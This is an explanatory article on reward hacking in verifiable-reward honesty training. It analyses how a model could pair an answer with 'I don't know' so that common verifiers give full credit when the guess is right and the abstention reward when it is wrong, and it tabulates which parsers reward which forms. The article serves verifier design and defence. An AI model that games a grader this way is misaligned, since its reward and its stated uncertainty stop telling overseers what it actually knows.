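# Answering and Abstaining at Once: Hedged Dual Outputs as Reward Hacking in Verifiable Reward Training

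## What is a hedged dual output, and why might an honesty reward encourage it?

A hedged dual output is a single response in which a language model both gives an answer and declines to give one, such as "The answer is 42. I don't know." A person reading this would ask which half to believe, but an automatic grader can only apply the rules its author wrote, and the author may not have anticipated such a response.

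Some researchers now train models to admit ignorance by giving full reward for a correct answer, less for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong answer. A response that contains both an answer and an abstention (declining to answer) might receive whichever reward is higher. That would be reward hacking, which means gaining reward through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. Researchers do not appear to have published a training run in which a model learned to attach "I don't know" to its answers for the reward, so the concern is so far mostly inferred from how the grading works.

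### How a program grades a response

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is a program rather than a person or a learned model of human preference. The method suits tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on how such training can make a model forget rare solutions, describes the common setup. The model writes a group of complete responses to one prompt, and each response receives one of two rewards based only on its final answer, typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 or −1 if it is not.

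The grading procedure as a whole is the verifier, and it has three stages:

1. **Extract.** A parser finds the answer in the response, usually in an answer slot, a marked place that the prompt told the model to use. From a response ending in `\boxed{42}` it takes "42".
2. **Compare.** The verifier checks the extracted text against a reference answer, ideally with some tolerance, so that "42.0" also passes.
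3. **Assign.** It turns the outcome of the comparison into a number, the reward.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this scheme for the reasoning model it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model had to put final answers to mathematics problems in a specified format, such as a box, so that fixed rules could check them. For programming problems, a compiler and test cases checked the answers. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of this part of the training because it had found them prone to reward hacking at scale. Fixed rules are probably safer for many purposes, but they also have gaps, and a response that fits two rules at once exploits one of them.

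The training algorithm in that work, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt (16 in DeepSeek's runs) and compares their rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

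Suppose a model produces four responses to a problem whose answer is 42. Three answer 42, 41 and 44, and the fourth says "I don't know". With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, the average reward is 0.25. The correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other three gets about −0.58, so training discourages the honest abstention exactly as much as each wrong answer.

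### Why right-or-wrong grading favours the guess

When abstaining scores the same as being wrong, a model has a reason to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, where an unsure student should always write something. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. The paper shows formally that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever one believes about the correct answer. Of the ten influential benchmarks it reviewed, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

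Model comparisons show this effect. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model. These are test scores, but the same arithmetic applies when the score is used as a training reward.

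### Adding a third reward value

The obvious repair is to separate "I don't know" from a wrong answer. A ternary reward does this with three values: 1 for a correct answer, a for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering now earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, against a certain a for abstaining, so answering pays only when

p > (a + λ) / (1 + λ).

With a = 0, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if λ = 1, more than 75% if λ = 3, and more than 90% if λ = 9. A designer can reach the same thresholds by giving wrong answers a reward of 0 and raising a. Kalai and colleagues noted in 2026 that a penalty of λ for errors creates the same incentive as a reward of λ/(1 + λ) for abstaining.

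In the group of four responses above, the ternary reward with a = 0 and λ = 1 gives 1, −1, −1 and 0. The average falls to −0.25, and the abstention now has an advantage of about +0.30. Training reinforces it, though much less than the correct answer (+1.51). *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains its reward with an even smaller group of one abstention and one wrong answer. A two-valued reward scores them equally, which gives GRPO no training signal, while the ternary reward scores the abstention higher.

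The idea predates recent language-model training. Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019), in *Learning When Not to Answer*, applied it to agents that answer questions by moving step by step through a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations. They added a "no answer" node and gave a neutral reward for choosing it. They also reported that an agent rewarded as much for "no answer" as for a correct answer learns to choose "no answer" every time.

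Recent designs for language models use quite different values. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) both set a = 0 and vary λ. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the penalty at 1 and varies a. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses only two reward values, but on short questions it gives stated uncertainty the same reward as a correct answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) has separate rewards for questions with and without an answer. On answerable questions, it scores "I don't know" lower than a wrong answer, to discourage needless refusals. The last column below is calculated from the other three as just described.

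| Design | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godin and colleagues | 10 | 0 | −0.1 | about 1% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues; *Honesty Is a Race* | 1 | 0 | −λ | λ/(1 + λ) |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* | 1 | a | −1 | (1 + a)/2 |
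| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* | 1 | 1 | 0 | no level: abstaining is never worse |
| *Abstain-R1*, answerable questions | 1 | −1 | 0 | any level: answering is always better |

The abstention reward a can also vary with the difficulty of the question. *TIAR* (2026) objects that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. In its alternative, a falls from 1 when every attempt at a question fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds.

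These numbers do affect behaviour, sometimes more than intended. *Honesty Is a Race* trained a small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) on grade-school word problems, about 70% of which it could already solve. At that accuracy the break-even penalty is λ = 2.34. The trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of held-out problems when the penalty was a quarter of that value, and on at least 99% when it was four times that value. With the larger penalty, it abstained on every problem that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. The reward had taught the model to abstain, but had hardly taught it which problems to abstain on. A model under that much pressure to avoid wrong answers would clearly benefit from a response that could still earn the full reward without risking the penalty.

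### Answering and abstaining in one response

The table above works only if every response belongs in exactly one column. This was always true for Godin's agents, because an agent finishes its walk at one node, which is either an entity or the "no answer" node. A language model writes free text, which can contain both an answer and an abstention.

The scoring formula in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues avoids the problem of dual outputs by assumption. It adds a point for correctness and a credit t for abstention, but stipulates that every abstention scores zero for correctness, so no response can earn both. A program enforces this rule only if someone writes it in. If the verifier looks for a correct answer first, and checks for "I don't know" only if it doesn't find one, a dual output earns 1 when the guess is right and the abstention reward a, instead of the penalty −λ, when it is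 wrong. A verifier that checks in another order may score the same output quite differently.

The layout of the response also matters, because a parser relies on positions and patterns. There are four forms to distinguish, and the reference answer is 42 in each.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer, then abstention | "The answer is 42. I don't know." |
| Abstention, then answer | "I don't know. The answer is 42." |
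| Both inside one answer slot | `\boxed{42, or I don't know}` |
| Abstention in the prose, answer in the slot | "I don't know how to solve this." followed by `\boxed{42}` |

The first two rows mean the same thing to a human reader, but a parser that keeps only the last statement it recognises treats the first as an abstention and the second as an answer. When the answer and the abstention share one slot, the outcome depends on how the verifier compares the slot with the correct answer. An exact match against "42" fails, while a search for "42" anywhere in the slot succeeds. When the abstention is in the prose and the answer is in the slot, a verifier that reads only the slot misses the abstention. The reverse is also possible, with the answer in the prose and "I don't know" in the slot.

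Most published designs require either an answer or an abstention in a fixed place. *Honesty Is a Race* requires a final line that reads either "ANSWER:" and a number or "ANSWER: I don't know". Mohamadi and colleagues have their logic-puzzle model put either a solution or "I don't know" between answer tags. *Abstain-R1* requires the phrase to be in a box. The verifier still needs a policy for responses that don't follow these instructions. *Honesty Is a Race* deducts the full λ for an answer that the parser cannot read, while Mohamadi and colleagues deduct half of λ for a format violation in their logic-puzzle runs. So a muddled response that counts as malformed is penalized as much as a wrong answer under the first design and half as much under the second.

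### Honest doubt is something else

A hedge can be perfectly reasonable. "Probably 42, but I am unsure" commits to 42 and tells the reader how far to trust it. If 42 is wrong, the only sensible reading is that the response gave a wrong answer, so it should earn −λ. In the same case, "The answer is 42. I don't know." could equally well be read as a wrong answer, which earns −λ, or as an abstention, which earns a, and the extra reward could come from this ambiguity.

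At least one grading rubric makes the same distinction. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) is a benchmark for embodied question answering, in which a robot answers questions about its surroundings. Its grading instructions count a best guess such as "Most likely red" as an answer, not an abstention. They also count a response that lists several plausible answers and then settles on one. A cruder verifier that searches the whole response for words like "unsure" would wrongly count an honest, qualified answer as an abstention.

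Kalai and colleagues conceded in 2025 that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is incomplete, since people also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question in return. They defended the three-way split as practical because it at least offers an "I don't know" option, unlike right-or-wrong grading.

The mixed response had a name, partial abstention, before anyone worried about rewarding it. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, defines abstention as refusal to answer a query but treats it as a spectrum in practice. Partial abstention may involve both answering and abstaining, as in the self-contradictory response "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." The survey formally represents abstention as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the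 system returns its answer, 1 is a full refusal, and everything between is partial.

Partial abstention is a broader notion than hedged dual output. It describes how a system behaves towards a user, and Wen and colleagues consider some of it an appropriate balance between giving an answer and withholding information. "Hedged dual output" refers, from the grader's perspective, to responses that both commit to an answer and abstain. The survey's example is a borderline case because it combines a qualified answer ("I suppose") with an abstention ("I can't answer"), and reasonable people could grade it either way.

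A verifier with three reward values has to classify a hedged dual output as either an answer or an abstention, much as some systems in the survey use a threshold to turn partial abstention into full compliance or full refusal. Either classification removes the advantage of hedging if the verifier applies it consistently, because the response then either takes the same risk as any other guess or earns only a, the reward for abstaining. Hedging becomes advantageous when the classification depends on whether the answer is right. A programmer can cause this unintentionally by testing for a correct answer before testing for "I don't know". Any particular verifier therefore needs to be checked for which of these forms it rewards, and how much.

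## How do rule-based verifiers read a response that contains both?

Most people who train a model on mathematics or multiple-choice questions can use a verifier from an open-source toolkit. These verifiers are designed to separate right answers from wrong ones, so they usually give a reward of 1 or 0 and have no category for "I don't know". PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer inside valid answer tags and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" inside the tags would earn the same 0.1 as a wrong number.

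A ternary reward requires adding a check for the abstention phrase. The reward for a hedged dual output then depends on how the parser picks an answer and on when and where the verifier checks for the phrase.

Many parsers ignore everything outside an answer slot, so the test responses below use slots. The reference answer is 42.

| Form | Test response |
|---|---|
| Answer first | `\boxed{42}` On reflection, `\boxed{I don't know}` |
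| Abstention first | `\boxed{I don't know}` My guess is `\boxed{42}` |
| Shared slot | `\boxed{42, or I don't know}` |
| Abstention in prose | I don't know how to solve this. `\boxed{42}` |

Some parsers look for a line that begins with `Answer:` rather than for a box. For those parsers, each box becomes an `Answer:` line with the same contents.

### Keeping the first or the last match

A parser that finds several answers can keep either the first or the last. *Equivalence Match*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's NeMo Gym training toolkit, contains examples of both.

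Its multiple-choice example uses a regular expression (a pattern for finding text) to find the first "Answer:" followed by a single letter. The code checks that the letter is one of the permitted options, A to D, and compares it with the reference. Suppose the correct option is B, and B replaces 42 in the test responses. The answer-first response scores 1 because the parser stops at B, before the abstention. The shared slot "B, or I don't know" also scores 1 because the parser ignores the rest of the line after the letter.

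The abstention-first response earns 0 because the pattern captures the word "I" in "Answer: I don't know" as if it were a choice. The code rejects it because I is not among the options A to D, and it does not look for a second match. On a question with nine or more options, the same code would record "I don't know" as option I. The result also depends on how the abstention is worded. "Answer: Unknown" does not fit the pattern, because the U is part of a longer word, so the search continues and finds a later "Answer: B". This applies to the condensed example, while the full NeMo Gym verifier for multiple-choice questions supports several other extraction patterns.

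For boxed answers, NVIDIA instead recommends using the last marker "so intermediate reasoning does not win". The example code finds the last `\boxed{` in the response, counts braces until that box closes, and returns the contents. If the box never closes, the parser returns nothing rather than trying an earlier box. The answer-first response now fails because its last box contains "I don't know", while the abstention-first response succeeds. The shared-slot response fails under the page's numeric comparison because "42, or I don't know" neither equals "42" as text nor converts to a number.

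The verifier for DAPO, a reinforcement learning method from ByteDance, also keeps the last match. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* contains an adapted version. It discards all but the last 300 characters of the response, finds the last `Answer:` in what remains, and takes the rest of that line. It then cleans up this text and the reference in the same way, and gives a reward of 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. A stricter mode checks only the last box in the final 100 characters, and its contents must match the reference exactly, without any clean-up.

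The default mode seems to rule out shared slots, since "42, or I don't know" is not identical to "42". But the clean-up removes more than formatting. If the line contains an equals sign, the code keeps only what comes after the last one. If the line contains a pair of dollar signs, which mark mathematics in the typesetting language LaTeX, it keeps only what is between them. It also deletes all spaces. Working through the code by hand gives these results:

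| Text after "Answer:" | After clean-up | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `42, or I don't know` | `42,orIdon'tknow` | 0 |
| `$42$, or I don't know` | `42` | 1 |
| `I don't know, but x = 42` | `42` | 1 |
| `I don't know` | `Idon'tknow` | 0 |

So the code can delete an abstention before the comparison. A model can trigger this unintentionally, because dollar signs and equals signs are common in mathematical writing. The last row shows that the clean-up also removes spaces, so a designer who adds an abstention check after it has to search for `Idon'tknow`, or honest abstentions will count as wrong answers.

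The reward also depends on line breaks. If a model writes "Answer: 42" and puts "I don't know." on the next line, the parser extracts only "42" and the response gets a reward of 1. If both are on one line, the parser extracts both and the reward is 0.

### Searching until something parses

Math-Verify, a widely used library from the AI company Hugging Face, is more forgiving. This addresses a problem with the company's public leaderboard of language models, which used to expect the exact ending "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that the leaderboard marked correct answers wrong when some models introduced them with other sentences.

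The library's README, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, describes a search with a precedence rule:

1. The parser tries patterns in order of priority, from the most specific answer format to the most general.
2. If a pattern matches in several places, the parser tries the last match first.
3. It returns the first match that it can convert to an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics.

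In the third step, Math-Verify uses the last match it can parse as mathematics, whereas a last-box parser uses the last box regardless of its contents. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), which used the library as its training verifier, describes it as extracting the "last parseable mathematical expression".

An answer-first response puts 42 in one box and "I don't know" in a later one, which the parser tries first. If "I don't know" fails to convert, the parser moves back to the earlier box, finds 42, and the response earns full credit, as if the model had never abstained. If "I don't know" does convert, the search stops and the response earns 0.

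The conversion might not fail, because a mathematical parser can treat a string of letters as variables and so might turn "I don't know" into a meaningless product. Hugging Face's *Releases*, the library's change log, mentions support for comparing strings of symbols such as "abc" and a fix to the handling of text in LaTeX expressions. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post that compares ways of grading the same mathematical answers, provides indirect evidence. It reports that Math-Verify could not extract text answers such as "Evelyn" from an `Answer:` line, and that putting the text in a box and running the library again fixed this, which suggests that the library can extract something to compare from a boxed word.

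The README and change log do not settle the question. The result might also differ between versions, since Hugging Face has changed how the library handles boxes several times, and PyPI, the Python package index, lists a further release, 0.9.0, from January 2026. Users can check the result for their own version and settings by running the library on this response.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* reproduces the pattern that Math-Verify uses for plain text outside LaTeX. The pattern matches only numbers and arithmetic expressions, so it can match "Answer: 42" but not "Answer: I don't know". A response containing both lines, in either order, should therefore count as 42.

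With its default settings, Math-Verify is therefore a poor tool for recognising abstentions, and a designer who wants to reward them needs a separate check. Suppose this check looks at the last answer slot and runs only if Math-Verify rejects the answer. If the parser falls back from "I don't know" to 42, the response earns 1 when 42 is right and the abstention reward *a* when it is wrong.

Hugging Face considered a different form of reward hacking when it designed Math-Verify. If the reference is an interval, such as all numbers between 1 and 2, the library by default rejects an equivalent inequality because, according to the Hugging Face README, a model could otherwise get the reward by copying the inequality from the question. For training, the README also recommends giving boxes top priority and turning off the repair of malformed LaTeX, so that the model has to write valid expressions.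 Neither recommended setting determines how to treat a valid box that contains an abstention.

A verifier can misread a response with several boxes even when the response doesn't abstain. According to the Hugging Face change log, the library used to merge the boxes in "\boxed{1} ahhh no it's \boxed{2}" into a single answer containing both 1 and 2. Version 0.4.1 stopped it from merging boxes that do not belong together.

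Sometimes a model splits a single answer across several boxes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares verifiers on a problem whose answer is ten integers, which the model had split between two boxes joined by "and". The `math_verify.py` script from the training library verl and OpenAI's o3 model, acting as a judge, both accepted the response, but the Math-Verify library itself rejected it. A rule that combines boxes gives fair credit for such an answer, but it also lets a model put a second guess in another box.

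Some practitioners avoid searching altogether. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends a strict mode that scores a missing or malformed box as unparseable instead of looking for a number elsewhere in the text. It recommends this even though fewer responses will then yield an answer. It pairs strict extraction with a tolerant comparison, using Math-Verify, so that 1/2 and 0.5 still count as equal. This combination is sensible because giving the model a second place to put its answer is harmful in a way that accepting equivalent notation is not.

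### Accepting any match

Other verifiers do not choose between candidates at all. They accept the response if any of the candidates is correct.

One example in NVIDIA's documentation compares every extracted candidate with every reference expression and accepts a single match. How lenient this is depends on the extractor. If it returns only one answer, accepting any match only allows for different ways of writing the reference. If it returns every box, both the answer-first and abstention-first responses earn 1, because the box with "I don't know" does not lower the reward. The shared slot still fails unless its contents are split into separate candidates.

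*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* uses a lenient rule to fix the scoring of text answers. It runs Math-Verify once on the whole response and once on the text after "Answer:", and accepts the response if either run succeeds. The author wanted to credit models that used either of two formats. But if the correct answer is 42, a response with 42 in a box and "Answer: I don't know" on the last line would also pass, and so would one with 41 in the box and "Answer: 42" on the last line. The author used this scorer for validation and for filtering sampled responses during training.

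Substring matching skips extraction altogether. FlexRAG, a toolkit for systems that look up documents before answering, includes a metric that counts a response as correct if any reference string occurs anywhere in it. All four test responses pass, as would "The answer is 142" or a list of every number from 1 to 100. At least one model has learned during training to exploit substring matching by offering several answers.

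With a two-valued reward, adding an abstention does not raise a response's score under these lenient rules. "42" and "42, or I don't know" both score 1 if 42 is right and 0 if it is wrong. But because the rules don't penalize the added abstention, a designer who later adds a reward for abstaining may end up rewarding the hedged response even when its answer is wrong.

### Searching for "I don't know"

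The simplest way to add that reward is to search the response for the phrase. The search can run before or after the answer check:

```python
# Phrase first
if "i don't know" in response.lower():
    reward = a
elif answer_is_correct:
    reward = 1
else:
    reward = -lam

# Answer first
if answer_is_correct:
    reward = 1
elif "i don't know" in response.lower():
    reward = a
else:
    reward = -lam
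```

The two versions give the same reward for every plain answer and every plain abstention, so ordinary tests would not reveal the difference. They differ only when the abstention phrase accompanies a correct answer. In that case the phrase-first version gives *a*, while the answer-first version gives the full reward of 1, which creates the incentive to hedge.

The table below combines these checks with the extraction rules. Each cell gives the reward when the reference answer is 42, followed by the reward for the same response when the reference is something else. The values come from working through the published code and descriptions by hand.

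| Rule | Answer first | Abstention first | Shared slot | Abstention in prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No reward for abstaining** | | | | |
| First `Answer:` letter (NeMo Gym example, with B for 42) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Last box (NeMo Gym, DAPO strict mode) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Last `Answer:` line (DAPO default) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0, but 1 / 0 with `$42$` | 1 / 0 |
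| Last box that converts (Math-Verify) | unsettled / 0 | 1 / 0 | unsettled / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Last `Answer:` line that converts (Math-Verify) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | probably 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Any box | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Substring (FlexRAG) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| **With a reward for abstaining** | | | | |
| Phrase anywhere, then last box | a / a | a / a | a / a | a / a |
| Last box, then phrase anywhere | a / a | 1 / a | a / a | 1 / a |
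| Substring, then phrase anywhere | 1 / a | 1 / a | 1 / a | 1 / a |
| Last box for both answer and phrase (exact match) | a / a | 1 / −λ | −λ / −λ | 1 / −λ |

A cell with "1 / a" marks a response that receives the full reward if the guess is right and avoids the penalty if it is wrong. Substring matching followed by a phrase search gives this result for all four forms. Even the strict last-box parser gives it for two of them. The parser is sound, but the phrase search covers the whole response, so a model can put its guess in the last box and an abstention anywhere else. When both checks look only at the last box and require an exact match, no form produces "1 / a".

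A phrase search over the whole response can also mistake ordinary reasoning for abstention when the model isn't hedging. A model working through a problem might write "I don't know yet whether n is even" and go on to solve it. The phrase-first rule would reduce the reward for that correct solution from 1 to *a*. The answer-first rule would give it full reward, but if the solution were wrong, it would give *a* instead of −λ. A model might therefore receive its first reward for hedging by accident. This depends partly on whether the verifier searches the model's reasoning or only its final response.

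The search can also miss real abstentions, such as "I do not know" or "I don’t know" with a curly apostrophe. A designer might add more phrases to the list, but that makes accidental matches more likely.

### How often phrase matching goes wrong

Researchers have measured this kind of error in refusals rather than in mathematics. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, tested ways of making a language model decline all questions about a chosen harmless topic, such as rivers. One technique instructed the model to reply only "Abstained". Llama 3.1 used exactly that word in 93% of cases and Gemma 2 in 82%, so instead of relying on a fixed phrase, the researchers searched for any of about thirty common expressions of refusal, including "I cannot", "I do not" and "illegal".

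To check this method, they labelled responses by hand and drew a sample of 934, half abstentions and half answers. Phrase matching classified 92.3% of them correctly. Most of its errors were answers mistaken for abstentions. It made this mistake on 61 of the 467 answers (13.1%), while it missed only 11 of the 467 abstentions.

When Vasisht and colleagues examined these false positives, they found responses that refused and then offered information, typically in the form "Abstained. I cannot provide information on ... However, here is some information on ..." This is very close to a hedged dual output with the abstention first. The researchers did not use the phrase matcher to train the models, so the models were not exploiting a reward. But a phrase matcher used in training would have counted these responses as abstentions from the start.

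The researchers then added a rule for changes of stance. If the text after the refusal is longer than 100 words and contains "however" or "but" before a word such as "can" or "here", the response counts as an answer. This cut the false-positive rate to 8.8% but raised the number of missed abstentions from 11 to 17. GPT-4o, prompted with examples for the same task, had a false-positive rate of 7.9% and missed 24 abstentions.

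The length rule would not help much with the dual outputs considered here. "I don't know. However, the answer is 42." has only five words after the refusal, so the rule would still count it as an abstention. Length is good evidence that the model has complied when it writes a long essay on rivers, but not when it gives a numerical answer, which can be a single token.

These error rates may not apply directly to honesty training, because the sample was balanced by design, the topics were general knowledge, and the models declined because of an instruction or an intervention, not because they lacked the answer. The 13.1% figure does show that mixed responses can be common enough to account for much of a phrase matcher's error, even when nothing rewards them.

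### How much the choice of parser changes the score

The choice of parser can greatly change the measured result for ordinary responses, not only for rare edge cases.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* shows this for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The author asked the models to solve each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 test eight times and to end each response with an `Answer:` line. But Qwen3's earlier training had taught it to put final answers in a box, so the models often produced only a box and sometimes produced both.

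Three scorers graded the same responses. The first, like the DAPO verifier, accepted only an `Answer:` line and compared text. The second looked for a box if there was no such line. The third, Math-Verify, also recognises equivalent expressions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the original models and for the same models after a separate round of training to shorten their reasoning.

| Model | `Answer:` line only | `Answer:` line, otherwise box | Math-Verify |
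|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 84.97 | 85.70 | 93.00 |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 84.17 | 84.55 | 91.00 |

For the original 8B model, the scores differ by almost 78 percentage points. Extracting answers from the box as well as from the `Answer:` line accounts for 59.6 of these points, and replacing the text comparison with Math-Verify accounts for the other 18.2. An earlier post, *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, found gaps of 20 to over 40 points between accuracy measured with the `Answer:` pattern and the figures in Qwen3's technical report.

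The scorers even give opposite results on whether the additional training helped. The 8B model's accuracy rose by 66 points under the `Answer:`-only scorer but fell by more than 3 points under Math-Verify. The training led the model to use more plain `Answer:` lines and less LaTeX, which affected the two scores differently. Accepting a match in either format recovered 129 of the trained 8B model's 4,000 responses, which removes most of the apparent drop under Math-Verify.

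The same conflict of formats would create a dual output if a model put 42 in a box and then wrote "Answer: I don't know". Both scorers that prioritize the `Answer:` line would extract the abstention and mark the response wrong, because the second scorer checks for a box only when that line is missing. Math-Verify would extract 42 and mark the response right. If a training run rewarded abstention, switching parsers could therefore change the measured abstention rate even if the model stayed the same.

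Small differences in punctuation can have similar effects. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a space or a full stop. Four common verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these variants, although all of them should have been accepted. Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. For the configuration that extracts LaTeX, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures. Xin used constructed variants, not model responses, so these are not error rates for a real training run. Still, a hedged dual output adds words and punctuation around an answer, and a misplaced full stop could change some of the rewards in the four-response table.

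One of the verifiers in that audit also crashed or otherwise failed to return a verdict on 12.7% of inputs. With a reward of 1 or 0, a designer can count such failures as wrong. With a ternary reward, counting "no answer found" as an abstention could let a model earn *a* with any text that fails to parse, whether or not the model admits to not knowing. Designers may be tempted to do this, especially if their library cannot recognise "I don't know" in plain text.

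## When does hedging earn more than answering or abstaining?

Whether a hedge earns more reward than answering or abstaining depends most on what the verifier checks first, and also on the three reward values and how likely the answer is to be right. The rewards for hedging given here are calculated from the reward rules, and nobody appears to have measured them in a training run.

### When the verifier checks for a correct answer first

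Let p be the chance that the model's answer to a question is right. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, a for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, the average rewards are:

- **Answering:** p − (1 − p)λ
- **Abstaining:** a
- **Hedging:** p + (1 − p)a, if the verifier looks for a correct answer first and falls back on the abstention

Hedging therefore earns (1 − p)(a + λ) more than answering, the chance of being wrong times the difference in reward between abstaining and answering wrongly. It earns p(1 − a) more than abstaining, the chance of being right times the difference in reward between a correct answer and abstaining. Both differences are positive whenever 0 < p < 1 and −λ < a < 1. Most honesty rewards meet the condition on a, because it only requires "I don't know" to earn more than a wrong answer and less than a right one.

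When a = 0.2 and λ = 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average whether it answers (0.6 − 0.4) or abstains. If it hedges, it earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average.

| Chance of being right | Answering | Abstaining | Hedging | Gain over the better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 30% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
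| 90% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The gain is largest at 60% because that is the threshold, (a + λ)/(1 + λ), at which answering and abstaining are worth the same. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call this kind of threshold Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a pattern recogniser should decline to classify. Hedging avoids the choice between answering and abstaining, so it helps most when neither is clearly better. A model that always knew whether it was right would gain nothing from hedging, since it could answer every question it would get right and abstain on the rest.

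When a = 0, a hedge earns p regardless of the penalty. The small model in *Honesty Is a Race* that abstained almost everywhere under a heavy penalty earned about 0. If it had hedged at its original accuracy of 70%, an answer-first verifier would have rewarded it with about 0.70.

If a model hedges every time, the ternary reward has only two values, 1 if the guess is right and a if it isn't, so it is in effect right-or-wrong grading. Training would still push the model towards accuracy, because it earns more by being right more often. But the model would have no reason to withhold a guess, and its "I don't know" wouldn't indicate whether it knew the answer.

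The calculation assumes that adding "I don't know" doesn't change the chance of being right, but a model could hedge mainly when its reasoning has gone badly. Its hedged answers would then be right less often than its plain answers to the same question. If a hedged guess is right with probability q, the hedge earns q + (1 − q)a. This beats the alternatives for any q above zero in the 60% row, but only for q above 75% in the 90% row. So the incentive to hedge survives a larger drop in accuracy on questions near the threshold than on easy ones.

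### When the verifier reads the response differently

Parsers set precedence in several ways, some accidental, and the order of precedence matters more than the numbers. The right-hand column below uses the same example, with p = 0.6, a = 0.2 and λ = 1.

| How the verifier treats a hedge | Average reward for hedging | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer first, abstention as fallback | p + (1 − p)a | 0.68 |
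| Abstention first | a | 0.20 |
| Last slot counts, and it holds the answer | p − (1 − p)λ | 0.20 |
| Last slot counts, and it holds the abstention | a | 0.20 |
| Separate rewards for answer and abstention, added together | p − (1 − p)λ + a | 0.40 |
| Exact match on a slot that holds both | −λ | −1.00 |

If the verifier checks for abstention first, the hedge earns the abstention reward a whether or not the guess is right. In any GRPO group it then gets the same advantage as a plain "I don't know", so training reinforces both equally. The model has no incentive to add a guess to an abstention, or to remove one. *TIAR* used this order in its training runs, where a language model first decided whether a response abstained and judged correctness only if it did not.

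An abstention-first rule gives hedges and plain abstentions the same reward, but hedges could still become rarer relative to plain abstentions during training. *F-GRPO* analyses a simplified policy that picks one response from a fixed list. In this setting, the update to a sampled response is proportional to its current probability times the difference between its reward and a baseline. If plain abstentions start out more common than hedges, and the reward for abstaining is above the baseline, plain abstentions get the larger upward update.

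If only the last slot counts, the model has to choose whether to put the answer or the abstention last before it learns whether the answer is right. The grader then treats the hedge as an ordinary answer or an ordinary abstention and ignores the text before it. The model therefore can't secure the reward for a correct answer if its guess is right and the reward for abstaining if its guess is wrong.

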